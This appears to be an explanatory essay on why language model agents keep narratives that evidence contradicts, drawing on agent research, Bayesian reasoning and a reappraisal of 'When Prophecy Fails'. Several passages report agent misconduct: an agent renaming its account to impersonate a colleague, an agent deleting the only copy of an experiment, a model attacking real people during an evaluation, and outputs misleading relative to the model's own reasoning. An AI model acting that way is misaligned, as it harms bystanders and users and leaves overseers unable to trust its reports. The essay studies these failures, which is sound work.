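# How language model agents reinterpret evidence that contradicts their working narrative

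## How an agent comes to hold a working narrative

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reasons about a task, calls a tool, reads the result and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times before it finishes. As it works, it builds an account of the situation, and it sometimes keeps that account after a result contradicts it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. An agent that needs a knife goes to a table and receives a description that includes one. The agent then reasons "I still need to find a knife" and searches elsewhere.

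The word "knife" was in the text the model had just received, but the agent did not use it and made one pointless search. Researchers describe such an agent as having a false belief. The term is convenient as long as "belief" means only what the agent's text, actions or answers to questions imply about the world, and not what, if anything, the model experiences. Wang, Leong and colleagues measured beliefs in cases like this with yes-or-no questions.

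### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of OpenAI's Codex CLI, a widely used agent that writes and edits code on the user's computer. The software first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a note on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model for its next response. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tool calls.

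The software that does all this is the scaffold, which Bolin and many other engineers call a harness. According to Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, it formats the prompts, routes the tool calls, adds each observation to the history, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. The full record of one run is called a trajectory. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, represent it as a sequence of steps, each made up of a thought, an action and the observation the environment returned. The runs they collected averaged 28 steps on software repair tasks and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, and the longest reached 200.

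Codex's requests to the model are stateless, meaning that the server does not supply the conversation history from storage. Codex therefore sends the history with every request, including the model's earlier output, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model's weights, fixed in training, do not change during the task. Anything the agent has learned about the job by step 50 is therefore available to it only as text in the prompt, and the model wrote much of that text itself.

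### What the model can read at each step

The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one call, input and output combined. Instructions, tool definitions, messages and tool results all count toward this limit. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used in training. Newer Claude models have a window of a million tokens.

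The input to each step may or may not include the model's earlier reasoning. On recent Claude models, the service keeps reasoning from previous turns by default. On older ones, it removes the reasoning once the associated tool calls are finished. Suppose an agent writes "I still need to find a knife" in its reasoning, a few lines after an observation that refutes this. If the service keeps the reasoning, that sentence becomes part of the input to every later step. Even if the service removes it, any plan, message or file that the agent based on it remains.

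Long tasks overflow even large context windows. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, that uses an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one set of software tasks. The usual solution is compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses while a language model summarizes the work so far, then continues with the summary in place of the original context. Scaffolds often compact well before the window is full because models become less accurate as their context grows.

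A summary leaves things out. In one web-research run reported in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, a summary made on a fixed schedule interrupted the agent's reasoning and dropped four facts it had already verified, and the model then had to guess. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) builds 200 tasks from runs in which an agent had succeeded, compacting the context partway through and testing whether an agent can still finish from the summary. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, finished 68.5% of the time, and the average across models was 56.7%. That is a large drop for runs that had originally succeeded, though some of it may be ordinary variation, because an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt even with its context intact.

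Compaction can also remove evidence that contradicts the agent's narrative. If the summary of the household task reads "searched the table, no knife yet", it keeps the false statement and drops the one line that could have corrected it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes more generally that decisions about what to keep in context are irreversible, and that it is hard to know in advance which tokens later steps will need. Its solution is to store the complete session log outside the context window, so that the agent can reread the events before a given moment. However, an agent may not reread the log to check something it already takes as settled.

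Memory files, which the agent writes for its own later use, carry text from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool*, Claude receives a standing instruction with this feature to look in the memory directory before doing anything else, record progress there, and assume that the context may be reset at any moment. For software projects that run over many sessions, the page recommends a progress log and a feature checklist, which the agent reads at the start of each session. It also advises marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end test, so that the log stays trustworthy. This is sensible because the agent starts the next session with the log but has not seen the work. Anthropic says that its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically loads up to 200 lines of Claude's notes from earlier sessions into the context at the start of a session.

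### The working narrative and where it sits

An agent's working narrative is its current account of what has happened, why, and what remains to be done. Most agents don't store this account in any single variable or file. Wang, Leong and colleagues point out that the common design, known as ReAct, appends every action and observation to one growing history, and the model must infer the state of the world from that history each time it acts. Part of the narrative is therefore written out, and part is only implied by the agent's next action. For example, an agent that searches for a knife is assuming that it has not found one, whether or not it writes this down.

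The written part of the narrative is most obvious in the agent's reasoning text, but it also appears in plans, progress notes, summaries and memory files, and in the messages that agents send one another when several work on the same task. Codex, for example, gives the model a tool for updating its plan, and each update goes into the history along with the other tool calls.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes its main example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting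 for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The agent's working narrative was that Alex had the question and the next step was to wait for the answer. Each status report repeated this narrative and became part of what the model read before writing the next one.

The same researchers examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. In 71 of the runs, the fault first affected the agents' working knowledge of the task, such as a plan, a fact sheet or a belief about what a web page showed. Usually, one agent then formed a belief and sent it to another, and an agent acted on it. The receiving agent may get the conclusion without the observation it came from, so it would struggle to notice that the two conflict.

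Human annotators had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In 37 of these, the new analysis placed the origin of the mistake earlier than they had, usually because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the "decisive" step acted on it. Claude, a language model, did the new annotation, and the paper does not measure its agreement with human annotators using the same protocol. Its placement fell within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 runs, which is some reassurance about the overall pattern but not much about any single run.

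### Disconfirmation

A disconfirmation is an observation that is much less likely if the working narrative is true than if it is false. If N is the narrative and o the observation, then o disconfirms N when

P(o | N) ≪ P(o | not N).

Suppose an agent's narrative N is "I have not yet come across a knife", and its observation o is a description of the table in front of it that lists a knife. The agent would almost never see that description if N were true, so o is about as strong as evidence against N can get.

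The definition doesn't depend on the agent's reaction, so an outside reader can identify a disconfirmation in a trajectory even if the agent never mentions it. The definition also allows for degrees, and the Alex Turner run contains both weak and strong examples. A colleague's silence is weak evidence that a message went astray. People are busy and the run lasted only 22 minutes, so silence would be fairly likely even if the right person had the message. A record showing a different recipient is far stronger evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that two observations in the log showed the evidence against the agent's belief, and that the agent responded to neither.

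A disconfirming observation must also have been in an agent's context before anyone can fault the agent for ignoring it. If compaction removed the line about the knife before the agent could use it, the agent lost the evidence, which is a different kind of failure and needs a different repair.

### Why long tasks make this matter

A false belief can do more damage in a long task than in a single exchange, because later actions rest on earlier conclusions and an error near the start can misdirect everything that follows. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents by hand and found that the failures came mostly from epistemic errors, which are mistakes about what is true rather than slips in carrying out a sound plan. They also found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no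 longer recover. In the multi-agent runs that had human labels, the median failure began 18% of the way through.

Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues looked at how often a step was wrong, depending on whether the step before it was right.

| Type of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

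These figures cover all kinds of mistakes, and they do not prove that one mistake causes the next, since a hard stretch of a task would produce a run of errors anyway. But the researchers also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as one would expect if agents were building on their own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for the effect in which errors in a model's earlier output make further errors more likely. From a manual reading of failed runs, it estimates that something like this occurs in about 20% of failures on one agent benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third, though it acknowledges that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective.

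A check of the final result can miss all of this. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. Successful runs can also mislead. In one, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. The agent that overlooked the knife might likewise find another one in a drawer and pass. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that when an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contradictory evidence, its reliability on new problems is unknown, so they examine the reasoning in the trajectory as well as the score.

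How often do agents keep an account that the evidence has contradicted? Why do they keep it when the contrary observation is often in the text they are working from? Does human psychology, including the well-known research on believers whose prophecies fail, explain what agents do, or is the resemblance only superficial?

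## When explaining evidence away is reasonable and when it is an error

Measuring how often agents wrongly keep a contradicted account requires a standard for when they should give it up. The standard must let agents keep an account despite some contrary results, because tests contain bugs, sensors fail and web pages go out of date. An agent that dropped its account at every surprise would also struggle to finish a long task.

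### Five responses to contrary evidence

Suppose a coding agent has repaired a function that handles dates. Its working narrative is that the repair is finished and the release notes come next. It runs the tests, and one that uses 29 February fails. The agent could respond in five ways.

| Response | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Not using the evidence | Starts on the release notes and never mentions the failure |
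| Noting it and carrying on | Writes "one test fails, for 29 February", then starts on the release notes |
| Reinterpreting it | Writes "that test expects the old date format, so the repair is fine", then starts on the release notes |
| Narrowing the claim | Reports that the repair works for every date except 29 February |
| Revising the belief | Concludes that the repair is faulty and reopens the function |

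Ríos-García and colleagues use the term "evidence non-uptake" for gathering a result and proceeding without incorporating it. The term covers both an agent that never mentions a failure and one that writes it down and carries on, but the two cases are worth separating. An agent that never mentions the failure may have overlooked it, and a reminder might be enough. If the agent has already written "one test fails", a reminder gives it no new information.

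Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, use "noticing without acting" to describe an agent that detects a change in the evidence but doesn't adjust its answer to match. They asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, after deleting that gene, PECAM1, from the dataset they gave it. The agent remarked that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left". This was partly reasonable, since the question was multiple choice and ruling out the other options is a legitimate way to reach an answer. But the agent should also have said clearly that the data could not settle the question.

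Reinterpretation means acknowledging the contrary evidence but giving it a reading that leaves the narrative standing. The reading may be true. Perhaps the test really does expect the old date format, in which case the agent is right to continue. Whether it has made a mistake depends on its grounds for the reading, and the response alone doesn't reveal those. (The reason an agent writes down may also differ from whatever produced its decision, a problem that psychologists know as rationalization.)

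Narrowing the claim can be an honest correction, and "every date except 29 February" tells the user something useful. But if the user's original complaint was about leap years, the narrower claim is evasive, because it sounds like a success but means that the repair failed. An agent that adds an exception after each failed test ends up claiming only that its code works where nobody has found a fault.

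Revising a belief can also be a mistake. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody had priority. They told the models that candidate B had priority, and all of them chose B. They then withdrew that statement and asked again. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score and was therefore still the right choice, they kept B only 46.7% of the time. Letting them write a short explanation first raised this to 74.5%. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so these figures may overstate or understate the performance of the much larger models behind today's best agents. Still, making agents quicker to change their minds could lead them to abandon correct conclusions more often.

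### Which assumption failed?

The agent expects the 29 February test to pass partly because it believes the repair is right. It also assumes that the test checks for the correct answer, that the test ran on the new version of the code, and that the computer has the right software libraries installed. Philosophers call these supporting beliefs auxiliary assumptions. If R is the claim that the repair is right, A is all the auxiliary assumptions together and O is the predicted result, then the reasoning after a failure runs:

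If R and A, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, not both R and A.

Nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, so when a prediction fails, at least one of the beliefs behind it is false, but the failure doesn't identify which. This is the Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this difficulty "holist underdetermination". It applies to software tests, and Quine thought it applied to all claims to knowledge.

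Scientists have sometimes been right to blame an auxiliary assumption. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated with Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers already knew of every planet large enough to matter. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Le Verrier later tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the calculations, and proposed a planet called Vulcan nearer the Sun. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit, so in that case Newton's theory was wrong.

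Le Verrier had reasoned in much the same way both times, and it took telescopes to show that one proposal was right and the other wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos based a general test on this risk of being proved wrong. *Science as Successful Prediction* contrasts two standards for accepting a theory. The simpler standard is that an experiment could in principle refute the theory. Lakatos prefers a stricter one, under which a new version of a theory must also go beyond the old one and lead "to the discovery of novel facts". A change that accommodates the awkward result but predicts nothing else is an ad hoc rescue. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its successive changes predict something new and at least some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they don't.

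The same criterion applies to the coding agent's explanations. "That test expects the old date format" predicts that the test file contains a date in the old format and that the test will pass once someone updates it. "It's probably an environment issue" predicts nothing in particular until the agent names the issue. Even calling the failure a one-off glitch predicts that it will disappear when the agent reruns the test. Astronomers needed telescopes and clear skies to look for Vulcan, but a coding agent can often check its explanation in seconds, so it has little excuse not to.

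Lakatos was judging research programmes that developed over years, and a dull explanation of a single failed test may be true without leading to any discovery. A weaker version of his standard is more useful for an agent. If an explanation rescues the narrative, it should also have a consequence that could turn out to be false, besides the result it was brought in to explain.

### How much two failed tests should count

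Logic leaves open which belief to blame, but probabilities can show how far each belief should suffer. Shaffer (2019), in *Explaining Evidence Denial as Motivated Pragmatically Rational Epistemic Irrationality*, sets out the standard rule. On learning evidence e, a rational believer's new confidence in a claim A should equal the old probability of A given e, which Bayes' theorem supplies:

P(A | e) = P(A) × P(e | A) / P(e)

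Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its code is right. A test fails with probability 0.1 if the code is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. After one failure, the agent's confidence should be

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.17 ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that two tests fail, and that the failures are independent, meaning that once we know whether the code is right, the result of one test gives no further information about the other. The agent's confidence should fall much further:

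(0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.8²) = 0.009 / 0.073 ≈ 12%.

The agent might instead assume that a single fault, such as a wrong setting that both tests use, explains both failures. If the code is right, the probability of two failures is then just the probability of that fault, which is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The result is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8²) = 0.09 / 0.154 ≈ 58%.

The arithmetic is correct. The difference between 12% and 58% comes entirely from an assumption about how the failures are related. The agent also ends up slightly more confident in the code after two failures than after one, because the supposed fault makes the second failure certain, while wrong code would make it only 80% likely. Once the agent accepts the shared fault as its explanation, further failures of the same kind count mildly in favour of the code.

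Shaffer describes an imaginary woman, Jane, who believes that childhood vaccines cause autism and dismisses the contrary studies as a conspiracy by drug companies. Her explanation has the same structure as the shared fault. A conspiracy large enough to produce one misleading study could produce ten, so the tenth study barely changes her belief.

The 58% figure also depends on the generous assumption that every false alarm comes from the one shared fault. If that fault has a probability of only 1%, and the other false alarms occur independently in each test, the agent's confidence after two failures should be about 20%.

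The agent can look for the fault instead of arguing about these assumptions. For example, it could run both tests on an older version of the code that it knows is correct, where they should fail only if the tests are faulty. Suppose this check catches the fault nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm, and that the fault makes both tests fail whether or not the code is correct. If the agent finds the fault, its confidence in the code returns to 90%, because the failures are no longer evidence about the code. If it finds nothing, its confidence drops to about 14%.

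| Evidence and assumptions | Confidence that the code is right |
|---|---|
| No test results yet | 90% |
| One failure | 53% |
| Two independent failures | 12% |
| Two failures, with one fault assumed to explain both | 58% |
| Two failures, and a check finds the shared fault | 90% |
| Two failures, and a check finds no shared fault | 14% |

Explaining the failures away is therefore reasonable only if the agent checks for the fault separately. The two failures can't serve as that check, because they are the evidence in dispute. Even if a shared fault was as likely as the agent supposed, 58% is only slightly better than even odds. An agent that writes "the failures are a test problem" and releases the code acts as though it had already run the check and found the fault.

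### Broken sensors and suspected tests

Some observations deserve to be dismissed. Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse in a mild climate and believes the greenhouse is warm, but its thermometer reports −40 °C. This reading would be very surprising if the greenhouse were warm, and about as surprising if the heating had failed, because the greenhouse would never get that cold. A broken thermometer is the most likely explanation either way, so the reading does not disconfirm the agent's belief.

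A reading of 4 °C is different, because a working thermometer would show that on a cold night with the heating off. If the agent blames the thermometer, it needs a reason, such as a second thermometer that disagrees. If it ignores the thermometer when it reads 4 °C but trusts it when it reads 21 °C, it is choosing readings to suit its narrative.

This case matters for measurement too. Wang and colleagues study belief inertia, the failure of an agent's measured belief to change after an observation that contradicts it. They put a yes-or-no question to the model after the history of the task and calculate

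A = y × [s(history) − s(no history)].

Here s is how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", and y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Subtracting the score without any history removes the model's general leaning on the question. A positive A means the belief is correct. Because the formula compares the belief with the true state of the world, an agent that rightly ignored a broken thermometer would still get a positive score. A test that measured only whether agents change their minds after contrary observations would count the sensible greenhouse agent as a failure. But the formula requires researchers to know the truth, which is easy in a simulated household and often impossible in real work.

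Distrusting data can be good science, and Zhang and Li's experiments offer a way to check whether agents are doing this. The researchers altered the data behind 18 biology questions so that it supported a different answer. Claude agents followed the altered data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A scientist might also reject data that contradicted well-established biology, but would presumably mention the conflict. In most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned it. Even when the altered data looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it only 67% of the time.

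The agents' prior knowledge seems to have played a large part. When the researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten questions about genes, the share of runs that followed the altered data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but when they saw the real names, what they already knew about the genes seems to have competed with what the files showed. Giving weight to prior knowledge is reasonable, and Bayes' theorem requires it. But it is a problem if the agent doesn't mention the conflict, because the user will assume that the answer came from the data.

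An agent may also explain oddities by supposing that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, which it was. A correct supposition is not an error, but the agent needs to handle it carefully, because "this is a test" can explain an odd name, a missing file or an unlikely coincidence equally well. Being in a test also doesn't mean that everything the agent encounters is fake.

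*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident from a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It was right that it was in an evaluation but wrong about the people. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, which says that it is fine to flag a suspected test but prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real. This is sensible even for an agent that is 95% sure it is in a test, because the consequences are real in the other 5% of cases.

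### Narrative lock-in and similar failures

Narrative lock-in lasts longer than a single reinterpretation, which an agent can check and drop a minute later. *Let It Go*, a paper on agents in open-ended tasks, defines it as the tendency to mistake a fluent, self-consistent and "causally closed" explanation (one that seems to need no further cause) for reliable fact. The agent then takes the explanation as given, which affects how it interprets later evidence, plans and acts. The paper reports preliminary results suggesting that researchers can induce this state deliberately.

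In the date example, lock-in might begin when the agent writes "outdated test, ignore" in its progress notes. Later, a customer reports a crash on 29 February, and the agent replies that the customer must be using the old date format. The agent now treats its guess about the test as a fact about the project and uses it to explain away evidence unrelated to the test. According to *Let It Go*, user corrections, reviews by a separate critic module, and the agent's own reflection often fail to end lock-in because they may start from the same false premise. For example, a reviewer who reads "outdated test, ignore" may just look for a formatting mistake by the customer.

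Confirmation bias is the human tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and to give it too much weight. A biased agent might run only the tests it expects to pass, whereas an agent in lock-in may run the hardest tests available and then explain away the failures. The two can occur together, but a person can also show confirmation bias towards an opinion that doesn't explain any events.

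Belief inertia can also occur without a story, and it concerns one belief before and after one observation. Wang and colleagues examined 100 cases in which agents had overlooked what they were shown. The agents had no strong view before acting, formed a wrong belief after acting but before seeing the result, and mostly kept that belief after seeing it. These beliefs were only one step old, whereas lock-in requires an explanation that governs how an agent reads several later pieces of evidence. One overlooked observation is therefore not enough to show lock-in.

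Goal drift is a change in what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, an agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. An agent that keeps its high-emission shares after that point may have drifted from its goal. Or it may have failed to notice that the fund has reached the required size, in which case its goal is intact but its account of the situation is wrong. We can't tell which happened from the trades alone, but asking the agent about both its goal and the size of the fund would help.

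An agent can also end up with a false account by deferring to a user who supplied it. If the user then retracts the account, an agent that was only deferring will drop it at once, perhaps even when other evidence supports it, whereas an agent in lock-in may keep it. So a test in which the user contradicts the agent without offering evidence mainly measures deference, and an agent that keeps its account in such a test may be reasonable.

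In knowingly false reporting, the agent tells the user something that contradicts what it has concluded. The UK's AISI found that an earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview, was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading relative to its own reasoning. A coding agent misreports in this way if it reasons that the 29 February failure is a real bug and then reports that the repair works. In lock-in, the agent's reasoning contains the same false claim as its report, so a monitor that only compares the two will find no mismatch.

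## What people do when a prophecy fails

People also hold on to accounts that events have contradicted. The most famous study of this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They described a small group near Chicago that expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. Neither came, and the psychologists reported that the most committed believers became more fervent. A year later, Festinger published his theory that conflicting beliefs or acts cause a discomfort that people try to reduce. He called this discomfort cognitive dissonance.

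An agent that explains away a failed test is a little like a believer who explains away a prophesied flood that never came. The comparison is only as good as the evidence about people, and a 2025 article drawing on Festinger's own papers argued that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails*, the book he co-wrote, are false.

### The flood that did not come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect the believers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers. The psychologists' book changed the names,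 so later writers often call Martin "Mrs. Keech".

The first deadline came on 17 December, when a caller who gave his name as Captain Video told Martin that a saucer would land in her yard at four that afternoon. The psychologists thought he was a prankster, but the believers removed all the metal from their clothes and waited. By half past five they had given up, and they later agreed that it had been a practice session. Martin then received a message that a saucer would come at 1:30 a.m., and they waited until 3:30.

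On the night of 20 December, Martin and her followers expected a visitor at midnight who would lead them to a flying saucer. At 12:05 nobody had come. Someone noticed that another clock showed 11:55, and the group agreed that it was not yet midnight. Five minutes later that clock struck twelve. The believers sat in near silence until about four, when Martin began to cry. At 4:45 she wrote down a new message saying that the little group had spread so much light that God had decided to spare the world. That afternoon they telephoned the newspapers. On Christmas Eve they sang carols outside while about 200 people watched, hoping that the saucers might arrive late.

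Some of these explanations were easier to check than others. The slow clock explanation concerned an auxiliary assumption, that the group knew the time, and it lasted five minutes because a clock could refute it. The "practice session" explanation at least implied that a real pickup would follow. The last explanation, later known as the Christmas message, predicted that the world would go on as usual. Everyone who had never believed in the flood expected the same, so no later event could count in the message's favour.

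Festinger, Riecken and Schachter had set out five conditions under which they expected believers to become more fervent after a failure:

1. The person holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what the person does.
2. The person has taken important steps for the belief that are hard to undo, such as giving up a job.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Undeniable contrary evidence arrives, and the person recognizes it.
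5. Other believers support the person.

Someone in this position cannot easily drop the belief or ignore the evidence. The psychologists predicted that such people would seek reassurance by recruiting others, because each new convert would make the belief seem more likely to be true. They reported seeing this in a group that had avoided publicity but began to seek it within hours of the prophecy's failure. They thought the same process might help explain why other religious movements, including early Christianity, persisted.

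### What Festinger's papers show

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) disputes both that the group was quiet before the flood date and that it was fervent afterwards. Kelly, an independent scholar, compared the book with UFO magazines of the time and the researchers' notes. According to Luke Lyman in *The Spectator*, some of those notes were in a box that Festinger's family had ordered an archive to keep sealed for 70 years.

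The psychologists had acknowledged only a brief burst of recruiting in August and September, but Kelly found evidence of more. In April 1954 Martin was already writing down messages that told her to spread the news. Charles Laughead publicized one of her messages in the magazine *Roundhouse* in May. In August he sent a letter about the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse*, with an announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Martin also tried to convert high school students, which annoyed local parents and police. One set of the researchers' notes describes several members trying to persuade five visiting boys. Laughead told the boys that only 144,000 people would be saved, which he called "pretty select."

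Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker than it looks. Riecken wrote on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and notes from the next day describe Martin handing callers over to "lieutenants". Both dates fall before the flood was due but after the missed pickup of 17 December, and the psychologists counted recruiting after any such disappointment as support for their theory. Kelly objects that this lets the timeline be adjusted to fit the data. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining their beliefs to a man who had come to sell them cemetery plots, which the book presents as part of the quiet period. When Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half on 18 December, the book presents it as an example of the new zeal.

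The evidence from April to October avoids this problem, and it shows that recruiting did not begin with a failed prediction. It is harder to say whether recruiting increased afterwards, because nobody counted. The group certainly became more willing to talk to reporters. Kelly suggests this was because the believers had been busy preparing to leave the planet before the date, and afterwards they wanted to answer the newspapers that were mocking them.

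Kelly's most damaging evidence concerns Riecken's standing in the group. Martin called him "Brother Henry" and told him shortly before the flood date that he was "the favorite son of the Most God". Riecken wrote in early December that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any kind of message. The psychologists had nevertheless presented themselves as observers who tried to influence the group as little as possible.

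Kelly uses Riecken's and Festinger's notes to reconstruct the night the prophecy failed. Martin first tried to rescue the prophecy with a message. Riecken called it "pretty dense", pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out. Martin wept and begged the group to stay together. Laughead followed Riecken outside, where Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead spoke at length about how much he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken thanked him, went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write. She then read out the Christmas message.

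Kelly concludes that Riecken drove all of this, including the message, but the notes support a weaker claim. Martin had already tried to explain the failure before Riecken criticized her explanation, and the group had decided three days earlier that a missed pickup was a practice session. Riecken's behaviour may explain why Martin tried again and why the others accepted the result, but she had started reinterpreting the failure without his prompting. Kelly also writes in the abstract that Riecken admitted having "precipitated" the climactic events of the study. In the note itself, Riecken wrote only that he had precipitated "quite a scene inside of the house".

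Laughead's speech loses more of its value as evidence. It is an unusually clear statement of a person holding on to a belief because of what he has already given up for it. But he was comforting a man the group revered, who had just said he was losing faith, so Laughead had good reason to sound more certain than he was.

Other observers had been strengthening the group's beliefs for weeks. Elizabeth Williams introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. She later pretended to receive extraterrestrial messages for another member. Martin took the mysterious arrival of Williams and a second observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of her prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their paid observers made up a third of the membership. The psychologists were therefore supplying part of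 the social support that their fifth condition required.

Kelly also says the authors knew their claims were false. The unreported recruiting does not settle this, since they may have thought it unimportant, but a story about a sealed box is harder to excuse. In the book, a believer called Mark has a sealed box containing some of his own papers and refuses to open it to get them out. The authors present this as a sign of his continuing faith. Kelly found that Riecken himself had put a "Seal of Protection" on a box and given it to Don Salzman, one of the paid observers. If both accounts describe the same box, the authors seem to have invented evidence that Mark still believed.

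### How long the belief lasted

Kelly grants that the believers kept their faith in the prophecy for some days. Martin fled to a house in Winnetka after Christmas, where the observer Marsh Ray heard her insist that aliens had been hiding in the Christmas Eve crowd. A young follower there said the younger people felt let down. Ray had also visited on Christmas Day, and he saw no leadership or recruiting.

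The group soon broke up. The psychologists blamed legal trouble, which was real. The police had a warrant for Martin and Laughead, Martin was threatened with a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. People may stop meeting for such reasons without changing their minds. Kelly argues that there was nothing special about Martin's group, quoting a historian's observation that some local saucer clubs of the period lasted only a few months. But if such clubs often collapsed anyway, the end of this one is weak evidence about the effect of the failed prophecy.

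Even readers without access to the archive had reason to doubt the book. A writer for Discover magazine found little evidence that anyone but Martin believed for more than a few days, and pointed out that the group broke up within weeks. Festinger's 1957 summary of the case left out the doubters and made the group sound more united than the book had a year earlier. The book classed only eight of the 33 people who attended the East Lansing meetings as heavily committed, and it described a woman who left for a drink with her boyfriend after the first missed pickup and never came back. The summary said that the 25 to 30 members had "believed completely", though the two figures may cover different people.

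Kelly's evidence that the leaders gave up comes largely from a 1955 article in the *Saucerian*, a UFO magazine. Martin told the magazine's editor that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead said, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Kelly treats Martin's remark as a disavowal and Laughead's as backtracking.

Laughead's remark looks very much like what Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, calls spiritualization, in which believers decide that an event they had expected to see did happen, but invisibly, on a spiritual plane. Laughead had expected a saucer to lift him off the ground, and he now suggested that the lifting had happened to his spirit. Melton's examples include the Universal Link, a network of groups that expected Christ to reveal himself through some kind of nuclear event by Christmas 1967. When nothing visible happened,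 a member in Michigan explained that people had taken the words too literally, and a year later she reported a great outpouring of spiritual energy.

Laughead's remark is a difficulty for Kelly, who writes that "only belief in Martin's specific prophecy and reinterpretation would qualify" as belief that survived the failure. A spiritual lifting is a reinterpretation of that prophecy, so the remark should count for survival, at least a little. But Laughead said "maybe", and Kelly found no sign that he ever preached the idea. The remark is good evidence that Laughead reinterpreted the failure, though it does little to show that he held any firm belief about it months later.

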